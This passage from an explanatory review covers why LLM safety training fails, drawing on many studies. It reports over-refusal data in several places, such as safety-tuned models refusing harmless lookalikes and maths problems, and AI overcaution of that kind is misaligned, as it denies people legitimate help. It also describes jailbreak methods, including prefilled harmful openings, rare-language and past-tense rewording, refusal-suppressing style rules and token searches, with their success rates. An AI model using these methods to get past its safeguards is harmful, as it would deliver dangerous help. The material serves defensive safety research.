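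The encoding test was part of a larger experiment in 2023 on those three models, all now long out of date. The researchers collected 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's examples for GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data. They ran each request through about 30 attacks and labelled the answers by hand. As a check, they tested the three best attacks on only GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 317 more requests that they had not seen while designing the attacks.

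| Requests | Model | Best single attack | At least one attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 curated | GPT-4 | 94% | 100% |
| 32 curated | Claude v1.3 | 84% | 100% |
| 32 curated | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 100% |
| 317 held-out | GPT-4 | 93% | 96% |
| 317 held-out | Claude v1.3 | 89% | 99% |

Without an attack, the models answered at most 3% of the curated requests. The companies had used requests like these to guide their safety training, so the training covered the subjects well, but not the different ways a request could be worded.

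Mismatched generalisation doesn't fully explain these numbers. The strongest attacks combined several techniques, some of which used the model's helpfulness to get past its refusals. The researchers also counted any on-topic answer as a successful attack, even if it was inaccurate or useless. They could not inspect the companies' training data, so they based their explanation on how the models behaved.

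Training a model to resist one family of attacks can leave it vulnerable to others, as happened with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. One popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of the curated requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Claude also over-refused, turning down a harmless control request in the same framing. Other attacks still succeeded on every curated request.

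Combinations of attack techniques were still a weak point in April 2026. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that combining techniques against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b raised the success rate from one of seven categories of harm (14.3%) with a single technique to five (71.4%).

### Languages with little training data

Rare languages are probably the best-measured case of mismatched generalisation. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta on the same harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining.

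| Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 10, including English, Russian and Japanese | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 7, including Arabic, Korean and Hindi | 78.9% |
| Below 0.1% | 6, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba | 43.9% |

The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the rarest group of languages, so they had not simply become erratic. The drop varied a lot between models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fell from 85.6% in the common languages to 28.8% in the rarest, while Google's Gemma 2 fell only from 94.5% to 70.3%. Aziz and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts fairly well in most of the languages, so at least part of the problem is that this distinction doesn't reliably lead to a refusal.

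As in Nguyen and colleagues' tests of translated requests, though, a model that fails to refuse does not always give a harmful answer. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that open models refused far more often in English than in Somali, with an average gap of at least 53 percentage points in each of seven categories of harm. But some of the Somali replies were neither refusals nor harmful, because the models were poor at Somali. The same may be true of some replies in the study by Aziz and colleagues, which measured refusals but not the quality of the answers.

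Aya-23 was the weakest model at refusing in Somali, although its developers had tuned it specifically for multilingual use. Training in many languages evidently did not extend its refusals to Somali, which is not one of the 23 languages it supports.

### Filling a gap after someone finds it

A harmful request can get past safety training with a much smaller change than translation into another language. Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed little more than the tense of each request. Within 20 tries, this raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for a small Llama 3 model, with GPT-4 as the judge. A stricter judge put the GPT-4o figure at 65%.

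One of the tested models, R2D2, had been adversarially trained against strings of extra tokens found by automated search. Changing the tense still worked on it for 98% of requests. R2D2 was a weak model to begin with and answered 23% of the direct requests, but its adversarial training clearly didn't help here. Two OpenAI models show a similar pattern. An older attack with extra tokens succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% with the newer GPT-4o, so OpenAI had apparently dealt with it. Changing the tense, however, worked slightly better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

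Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to close the gap. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested the fine-tuned model on the other 50 requests and counted how often it refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

| Refusals in the training mix | Harmful answers within 20 tries | Harmless requests refused |
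|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The new refusals extended to requests that were not in the training data, so the model had learned something general about harmful questions in the past tense. This supports the view that the original gap came from missing training examples. It also suggests that refusals generalize more easily to new subjects than to new forms of request. With so few examples, though, the model also began to refuse harmless questions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to reduce this trade-off, but a developer can add such examples only after someone notices they are missing.

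### How far refusals do spread

Safety training does work on some prompts that were not in the training set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusals carry over to many rewordings, and they cite earlier studies in which the effects of preference training carried over from English to other languages. Aziz and colleagues' results are consistent with this for widely used languages. Recent commercial models also do well on straightforward requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 rarely gave harmful responses to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but repeated prompt injections still got past it in most of the company's coding scenarios.

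*CHASE* (2026), a paper on automated red teaming, points out that researchers tend to test a defence on the same attack family they trained it on. The results therefore often reveal little about how far refusals spread. A defence from November 2026 is an exception, and its results are the best evidence that training on a few plain examples can make refusals spread widely.

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) left the weights of five open models unchanged and trained a tiny add-on. It strengthens or weakens the output of selected attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between positions in the text. In one version of the experiment, they trained the add-on on just 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, with no attacks. They then tested it on 2,115 harmful prompts, 235 for each of nine attack types.

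With the add-on, the models rejected an average of 96.4% of these prompts, compared with about 71% without it. They still gave helpful answers to 98.5% of ordinary harmless requests, and their refusal rate on harmless requests that sound harmful rose only from 8.6% to 10.3%. These two results matter because a model can reach a high rejection rate by refusing everything. Models given conventional safety fine-tuning on a similarly small dataset also rejected about 96% of harmful prompts, but they gave helpful answers to only about 25% of ordinary requests.

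This is a problem for the simplest version of the coverage argument, that a model resists only the attack families it has trained on. The five models already refused most of the test prompts before the defence, so they did not have to learn refusal from scratch from the 15 examples. The examples probably made existing refusal behaviour easier to trigger. If so, a small training set can close a large gap, provided the model can already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

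The nine attack types are less varied than they sound. One is the plain harmful request, which the add-on had trained on, though leaving it out barely changes the average, to 96.1%. Six are closely related automated searches for strings of tokens. The other two are jailbreaks written by people and prompts that a language model refines step by step. None of the nine relies on encodings or rare languages, where mismatched generalisation is most obvious.

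The main test also did not tailor its attacks to the defence, but Obidov and colleagues ran a separate test that did, again with an add-on trained on 15 plain harmful requests. They ran one of the token searches and the step-by-step refinement directly against the defended models. These models rejected 85.2% of the attacks on average, compared with 94.7% for the same two attack types without this adaptation. Adapting the attacks therefore nearly tripled the share that got through, from 5.3% to 14.8%. The defended models still did much better than the undefended ones, which rejected about 59% of such attacks. Results varied between models, and DeepSeek-7B's rejection rate against the token search dropped from 93% to 71%.

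## The conflict between being helpful and refusing

Some jailbreaks state a harmful request openly in plain English, rather than in a wording that safety training missed, and add an instruction that a helpful model would normally follow. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks to competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict.

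### How a harmless instruction displaces a refusal

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) includes two attacks that exploit the conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful requests. One asks the model to begin its answer in a cooperative tone. The other sets style rules that exclude the usual phrases of a refusal. Neither instruction is harmful by itself, and developers train models to follow harmless instructions. Once an answer begins helpfully, pretraining makes the model much more likely to continue than to refuse, because few documents begin that way and then break off into a refusal.

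The researchers also ran altered versions of the instruction to check that its content mattered, rather than just the presence of extra text. They replaced the cooperative opening with a neutral greeting and inverted the style rules to encourage refusal phrases. The table gives the share of the 32 curated requests that got an on-topic answer.

| Added instruction | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
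| None | 3% | 0% |
| Cooperative opening | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral opening | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |

The first comparison on GPT-4, seven successes against two, is suggestive at best because there were so few requests. The second, eight against none, is much more convincing. The results still don't fully separate competing objectives from mismatched generalisation, because prompts with odd style rules may also have been rare in the safety data.

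Wei and colleagues think the root cause is the training objective, which more data or a larger model would not fix. The objective for InstructGPT included the KL penalty and a term for predicting pretraining text, so even safety training had to balance refusals against keeping the model close to what it was before. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to build in human values from pretraining onwards.

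### Can training remove every harmful answer?

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, give a statistical argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable. They split a prompt into a concept, which is what the prompt is about, and a query, which is the way of asking. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. The argument needs three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query only changes how likely each one is.
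- Safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, and few of the possible answers are irrelevant.
- By rewording the query, an attacker can move the model's probabilities up to a distance ε towards harmful answers.

A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the probability of a harmful answer is at least *p*. The threshold should be small, since an attacker who repeats the prompt needs about 1/*p* tries on average to get one harmful answer.

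Now consider every possible way to spread probability over *n* answers, of which *h* are harmful. The model resists the attacker only if its own distribution is safe and more than ε away from any jailbroken one. The theorem, rearranged, puts a ceiling on the chance of that:

P(model resists) ≤ γ · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

a ≈ (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The bracket after γ is roughly the share of all possible distributions that the attacker cannot reach, or an upper limit on that share. The factor γ is the highest density of trained models in that safe region, relative to a uniformly random choice.

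With 101 possible answers, 21 of them harmful, and a threshold of 10%, *a* is 10/3. Only about one distribution in 2,300 is then safe, even from an attacker who cannot reword anything (ε = 0). When ε is 0.1, only about one in 136,000 is safe. In either case, a model picked at random would almost certainly be breakable.

But developers don't pick models at random. If training reliably put models in the safe region, γ would be at least 2,300 in the first case, and the ceiling would be 100% or more, so it would rule nothing out. Su and colleagues accept that their result holds only if training does not concentrate models in an "extremely safe area". They do not prove that training can't do so, and they assume the attacker's power instead of measuring it. The theorem therefore does not estimate how long a real attacker would search or how much damage the answer would do. It also does not cover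 conversations with several turns.

The second assumption is easier to defend. As the formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows, training that starts from a model with some chance of a harmful answer never brings that chance to exactly zero. Su and colleagues therefore propose changing what the penalty compares. For harmful prompts only, it would compare the new model's answers with the starting model's answers to a safer version of the prompt, xₛ. The optimum becomes

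π(y|x) = π₀(y|xₛ) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In the experiments, xₛ is the original prompt preceded by a reminder about ethical standards. In the earlier example, ordinary training cut the chance of a harmful answer from 90% to 2.2%. If the reminder lowered the starting chance to 50%, the modified training would reduce it to about 0.25%, given the same reward gap and β.

The measured gains were smaller. Su and colleagues applied the change to direct preference optimisation and tested the result on plain requests and ten kinds of attack. The average share of test prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench, two standard collections. A general helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6. With a different reminder, the HarmBench figure was 41.9%, almost no improvement. The anchor to the starting model seems to explain part of the problem,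 but most of the successful attacks still worked after this attempt to change the anchor.

### What refusing more costs

Since a model can stop every attack by refusing everything, its attack success rate means little without its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open models. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones:

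| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). Qwen did well on both and Airavata did badly on both, so a high refusal rate does not guarantee safety, and the trade-off does not take the same form in every model.

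But a comparison between models cannot show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. Qwen and Airavata differ in their data, training and general ability, and these differences could easily hide a trade-off within each model. The harmful prompts were a fixed list, with no attacker adapting to the model. Two language models were used to judge the answers, and their ratings matched closely on over-refusal but much less on which answers were harmful.

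Making a single model respond more safely can also make it refuse more harmless requests, though the increase is sometimes tiny. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, using the same weights with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation). Without one, 94.67% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused none of the harmless requests. With the system prompt of the company's consumer app, which includes safety instructions, 99.53% of its responses to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused 0.34% of the harmless requests.

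Making a model safer increases over-refusal more on difficult prompts. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), a safety instruction cut the attack success rate across test prompts from 26.5% to 13.8% but raised over-refusal from 11.6% to 19.6%. The researchers then optimised how strongly the instruction acted on the model. The best compromise cut attack success to 9.1%, with over-refusal at 20.9%. This is a better trade-off than the plain instruction gave, but every version that lowered attack success during the optimisation also raised over-refusal a little.

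The same thing can happen from one commercial model to the next. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often.

### Training a model on its own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) give the clearest measurement of how much safety fine-tuning reduces helpfulness, in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They wanted to train a particular model on the attacks it was worst at resisting, so they had it answer 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak 64 times each. Three moderation models voted on whether each answer was harmful, and the share of harmful answers became the prompt's hardness score.

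The researchers removed prompts that never got a harmful answer, because they gave the model nothing to correct, and prompts that always got one, because they provided no safe answer to copy. This left 2,388 prompts for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and 2,488 for one with 3 billion. They trained each model on the hardest half of its own prompts, with one of its own safe answers as the target. For comparison, they also trained on a random half. In further runs, they alternated the attacks with an equal number of harmless requests disguised in the same ways.

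| Model | Extra training | Attack prompts with a harmful answer | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B | Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B | Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| 8B | Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 8B | Random half and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 3B | None | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
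| 3B | Hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3B | Random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| 3B | Hardest half and lookalikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| 3B | Random half and lookalikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training on attacks alone nearly stopped the harmful answers, but it also taught the models to refuse almost anything that looked like a jailbreak. With a second set of harmless lookalikes included, the refusal rate on lookalikes rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Fine-tuning itself does not explain most of this increase, because training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts instead raised the rate by only 3 to 10 percentage points.

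In a hypothetical set of 100,000 requests, 100 are attacks, 1,000 are harmless lookalikes, and the other 98,900 resemble the plain harmless prompts in the test. By a rough calculation, training the 8B model on the hardest half would prevent about nine harmful answers but cause about 600 extra refusals of lookalikes and 27,000 of ordinary requests. Real traffic is probably easier than these test prompts, which come from a safety dataset, but harmless requests usually outnumber attacks so heavily that even a small rise in over-refusal affects many people.

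Adding lookalikes to the training data reduced refusals of lookalikes to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one, but raised attack success by 2 to 6 points. When the data included lookalikes, training on the hardest attacks protected the models better than training on a random half of the attacks, but also made them refuse more lookalikes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, which includes easier attacks, may teach a finer distinction between attacks and lookalikes.

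Both models belong to the Llama 3 family, and the researchers chose to stop at half of the prompts only after looking at the spread of hardness scores. The prompt set was tailored to each model but fixed, and nobody searched for new weaknesses in the models after training.

### Why refusals spread to harmless prompts

A harmful training prompt contains plenty of harmless language. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Asking for help and making a video are both harmless, but a model trained to refuse this prompt may learn to associate them with refusing.

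Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else. Before fine-tuning, a Llama 3 model with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After fine-tuning on only the harmful prompts and refusals, it refused all of them. It still refused 71% when ordinary harmless examples were given most of the weight in training. The refusal rate fell as the harmless versions were reworded to be less like the originals, reaching 45% for the loosest paraphrases.

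*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds that refusals spread most to prompts that the network processes similarly to toxic ones. This similarity stayed high throughout safety training for harmless prompts that merely seem toxic. Over-refusal appeared early in the fine-tuning.

If a model comes to associate harmless wording with refusal, training it on the right harmless examples should break the association. Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless examples on the same Llama 3 model, one of about 22,000 general instructions and one of 248 examples made from the cleaned-up prompts.

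| Harmless examples in training | School maths problems refused | Difficult harmless lookalikes refused | Harmful prompts not refused (Sorry-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| 22,000 general | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The model refused 96% of school maths problems, so it had plainly learned the wrong rule, and a few matched examples largely corrected this. However, the general examples they were compared with are an unusually weak baseline, and the researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases. The matched examples also let more harmful requests through, so they did not remove the trade-off for prompts that are harder to classify than arithmetic.

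### Agents that need to act safely

Refusing is often the safe choice in a chat, but it may not be for an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. An agent that refuses to dispatch firefighters to a burning building is neither helpful nor safe. Many requests are legitimate but risky, such as a request to free disk space without deleting important files.

Plaut (2026) studied such requests in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Judge models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. An agent that acts without checking can score 3 for helpfulness and 0 or 1 for safety, while one that refuses outright usually scores 3 for safety and 0 or 1 for helpfulness. An agent that checks the relevant information before acting can score 3 on both.

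Plaut collected attempts from 27 models and used them to train four open models with direct preference optimisation. Some runs rewarded safety first and helpfulness second, others the reverse, and others the average of the two scores. The tests used tasks that the model had not trained on and a judge that had not scored its training data. To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut used

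persistence = (safety after S then H − safety after H) / (safety after S − safety after H)

where S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. The value is 1 if the later helpfulness training takes nothing away and 0 if it undoes the safety gain completely. The average was 0.84. In the opposite order, helpfulness persistence was only about 0.04 to 0.11, so later safety training wiped out nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness.

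This contrasts with Tülu 3, whose resistance to jailbreak templates fell during later preference training. But the Tülu 3 tests measured whether the model could recognise and refuse disguised harmful requests, while most ToolEmu tasks require care with legitimate ones. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

No order of training produced an agent that was both safe and helpful. Across all the runs, helpfulness fell as safety rose, along a roughly straight line (R² = 0.77). Training on the average of both scores produced an agent on the same line, even though the training data contained attempts that did well on both. This failure may be due more to the training method than to a conflict between the two goals, since Plaut tested only one method on one benchmark, and the combined score left far fewer usable training pairs than either score alone.

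*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports a better outcome for agents that operate a computer. The researchers trained the agents on demonstrations of completing tasks, refusing, and handling a risk, and varied the mixture while keeping the number of training steps the same.

| Demonstrations | Tasks completed (OSWorld) | Attacks avoided (OS-Blind) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Tasks and risk handling | 53.2% | 13.0% |
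| Tasks, risk handling and refusals | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| Tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |

The model trained on the full mixture avoided ten times as many attacks as the one trained on tasks alone, and completed no fewer tasks. Replacing the risk-handling examples, which show what to do instead of refusing, with more refusals made the model barely safer and lowered task completion by 6.5 points. Refusals did reduce task completion, since the model trained without them completed the most tasks, but the risk-handling examples offset this reduction.

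### Is the conflict inherent?

A simple model helps to separate two things that stricter training might do. Suppose a language model gives each prompt a danger score and refuses if the score is above a threshold *t*. The scores of harmless prompts follow a normal curve around 0, and those of harmful prompts a normal curve around *d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then

over-refusal = 1 − Φ(t)

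harmful prompts answered = Φ(t − d)

With *d* = 2 and *t* = 1, both error rates are 16%. Lowering *t* to 0 cuts harmful answers to 2% but raises over-refusal to 50%. Keeping *t* at 1 and raising *d* to 3 also cuts harmful answers to 2%, but leaves over-refusal at 16%. For a given *d*, reducing one error increases the other, but a developer can avoid this tradeoff by training the model to better distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

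The results of Gupta and colleagues look mostly like a shift in the threshold for refusing. Among the five versions of each model, those with lower attack success always refuse more of the lookalikes in the table. No version is better than another on both measures, although the paper describes its mixtures with lookalikes as strictly better trade-offs than training on attacks alone. Adding lookalikes restored helpfulness for a relatively small loss of safety, without showing that the models had become better at telling attacks from lookalikes.

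Other results do suggest a larger *d*. The AttentionSwitch add-on made models reject far more harmful prompts with little extra over-refusal. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trained one model to answer and another to give feedback on the answers, which reduced both unsafe answers and over-refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) also aims to reduce both errors, by changing what the model is rewarded for while it reasons. The proportions of the training data may matter too. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) found that a small Portuguese model did better on both errors with 40–50% general data than with mixtures at either extreme, but the test used only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts, so the difference could easily be chance.

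Much of the measured conflict between helpfulness and refusal comes from poor training examples and crude rewards, so developers can reduce it. Some of it would remain even with perfect training, because the text of a request does not always reveal its purpose. A locksmith's apprentice and a burglar can send the same question about picking locks. Without other information, the model must treat them alike, so it will either help the burglar or refuse the apprentice.

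People also disagree about which answers are harmful. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on harmful requests, and much of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic chose to grade strictly and counted many such answers as failures because they gave practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use.

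## What safety training changes inside the model

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly teaches a model how to begin a refusal. When they gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The training changes which tokens the model is likely to write first but leaves its later predictions close to those of the base model, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

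Shallow alignment concerns how much of the answer the training affects, not which prompts it covers, so it can leave a model vulnerable even on a request that appears word for word in the training set.

### The change at each token

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

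Suppose training lowers the probability that the model begins a harmful answer from 90% to 1%, but leaves the probability that it continues one at 95%. The model then answers harmfully about 1% of the time when it writes the whole answer itself, but still continues harmfully 95% of the time when a harmful opening is already in place.

To test whether real models behave this way, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions. They gave the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma the same instruction and the same first tokens of a harmful answer, then compared what the two versions predicted next. They measured the difference at each token using the KL divergence, the same quantity used in the KL penalty. In both model families it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so a few tokens into a harmful answer,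 the chat model's predictions were much the same as the base model's.

The chat versions had also learned to follow instructions, so some of the early divergence may be unrelated to safety. The small later divergence is stronger evidence, because it means all of the post-training together changed those predictions very little.

The researchers also tried the reverse and made the base models start their answers with a refusal. This table shows how often GPT-4 judged the rest of the answer harmful.

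| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, someone who starts by declining a request rarely goes on to comply, and the base models had learned this from pretraining. Safety training can therefore make a model look almost completely safe just by making it likely to start with a refusal.

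### When someone else writes the opening

The simplest way to exploit shallow alignment is to write the start of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Without that opening, Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered the 330 instructions harmfully. It did so for 42.1% of them when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and for 57.0% when given the first 40.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much newer model than Llama 2 (2023), has the same weakness. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer. They used the same short text every time, so an attacker would not need to tailor it to each request.

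The supplied text clearly caused the change. The test does not show how deep Kimi's safety training goes, because it lacks a comparison with a version of the model without that training. A few lines of text can also do more than get the model past the first token, such as adding context that makes the request seem acceptable. Still, the near-perfect refusal rate on direct requests was almost useless for predicting how the model would continue an answer that had already begun.

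A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop users from writing part of the model's answer. But Moonshot AI offers the weights of *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* for download on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and anyone who runs the weights controls all the text the model reads, including the model's side of the conversation.

Other attacks get the model to write the compliant opening itself. Automated searches for adversarial strings usually look for one that makes such an opening likely. Increasing the randomness of the model's answers can have a similar effect, since the model eventually picks a first token that doesn't lead to a refusal. Qi and colleagues suggest that shallow alignment helps explain why these attacks work, though they don't think it accounts for every vulnerability.

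### Training a model to recover

If safety training covers only the opening of an answer, developers could train the model to refuse from further in. Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 examples, each containing a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse straight after the instruction, as in ordinary safety training. The other half, it first saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to refuse from there.

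The resulting text breaks off abruptly and switches to a refusal, which a person writing demonstrations would rarely do. To keep the model helpful, the researchers also trained it to reproduce its own earlier answers to ordinary instructions, and gave this part of the training 80% of the weight.

The table shows the share of harmful requests for which each attack got a harmful answer. Names in brackets are the sets of requests.

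| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied (HEx-PHI) | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied (HEx-PHI) | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Search for a string of tokens (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Search for a string of tokens (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

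Recovery training helped most against the attack it imitated, but it also helped against two attacks that were not in the training data. The token searches still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests, and Qi and colleagues expect that an attacker who adapts to the defence could do better. Meade and colleagues had found that their triggers had no effect on this model after 100 steps of search, but the "before" column shows that a different search could break it.

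Safety fine-tuning slightly lowered the model's score for general helpfulness, from 51.8 to 49.5, and barely changed its scores for knowledge, mathematics and programming. None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal.

### Why later tokens change so little

Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness partly to the training data, whose demonstrations don't include answers that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the model writes. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful opening that could lower its reward.

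Even ideal training with a KL penalty would leave some of this weakness, because the formula for the optimum applies to the rest of an answer as well as to the whole. If the starting model is almost certain to continue a particular harmful opening, the ideal trained model can still be likely to continue it, no matter how rare the opening itself has become.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give another explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, based on how predictable a refusal is once it has begun. They use the term "autoregressive consistency" for a language model's tendency to continue a text in the way it started. Before safety training, a model may assign a low probability to refusing a harmful request, but after "I cannot fulfill" it already assigns a high probability to the rest of the refusal. Safety training therefore has little to correct in the later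 tokens.

The mathematics comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. If the next token in the training text has score *z*, its probability is

p = exp(z) / S

where S is the sum of the exponentials of all tokens' scores. Differentiating with respect to *z* gives

dp/dz = exp(z)/S − (exp(z)/S)² = p(1 − p)

The derivative of a token's probability p with respect to its score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. When p is close to 1, a small change in the score hardly changes the probability.

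The derivative is also tiny when *p* is close to 0, which might suggest that surprising tokens teach the model little too. They don't, because supervised training minimises −log p, and the derivative of that has size p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p:

| Probability of the next training token | p(1 − p) | Size of the training signal, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

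A surprising first token such as "I" produces a strong training signal, while the predictable tokens after it produce weak ones. Training barely changes the predictions for these later tokens, so they stay predictable and their next update is weak too. Lyu and colleagues prove that this repeats at each step, both for training on demonstrations and for direct preference optimisation. In preference training, the later tokens of the rejected harmful answer are also predictable, so training mostly lowers the probability of its opening.

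The proof assumes that after some point in the answer, the starting model is almost certain of every token. The researchers tested this on the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, using the same 256 pairs of refusals and harmful answers that Qi and colleagues had trained on. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, well below what the proof assumes.

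p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. The average probability is about 0.5, so the average training signal, which is 1 minus that probability, is also about 0.5. It would be only 0.01 if the model were nearly certain of each token. Later tokens may get a weaker signal than a surprising first token, but not a negligible one, and a refusal has far more later tokens than early ones. Qi and colleagues quote one refusal that is 325 tokens long.

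The proof's central bound has the same problem. If the model gives the expected token a probability above 1 − ε, the combined size of all the softmax derivatives is at most √(2ε). That size can never exceed 0.5 anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.125, which means a probability above 87.5%. The theorem also requires training steps small enough that the weights don't move far in total.

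Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a "soft" version of the assumption. They correctly point out that 0.5 is a high probability for one exact token in open-ended text, where many wordings would work equally well. But the size of the training signal depends on the exact token. Predictability probably explains part of the pattern, but the proof does not show that it explains all of it.

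Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute more of the problem to token position. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so training adjusts the computations behind them to improve many predictions at once, while a late token has little effect beyond its own prediction.

The two accounts differ on how well a model learns from a surprising token late in an answer. Recovery training tests this, because a refusal that interrupts a harmful answer after 50 or 100 tokens is very surprising. The model learned to refuse this way from only 256 examples, so a late position evidently does little to prevent learning when the signal is strong. This favours the account based on predictability, although position could still play a smaller part.

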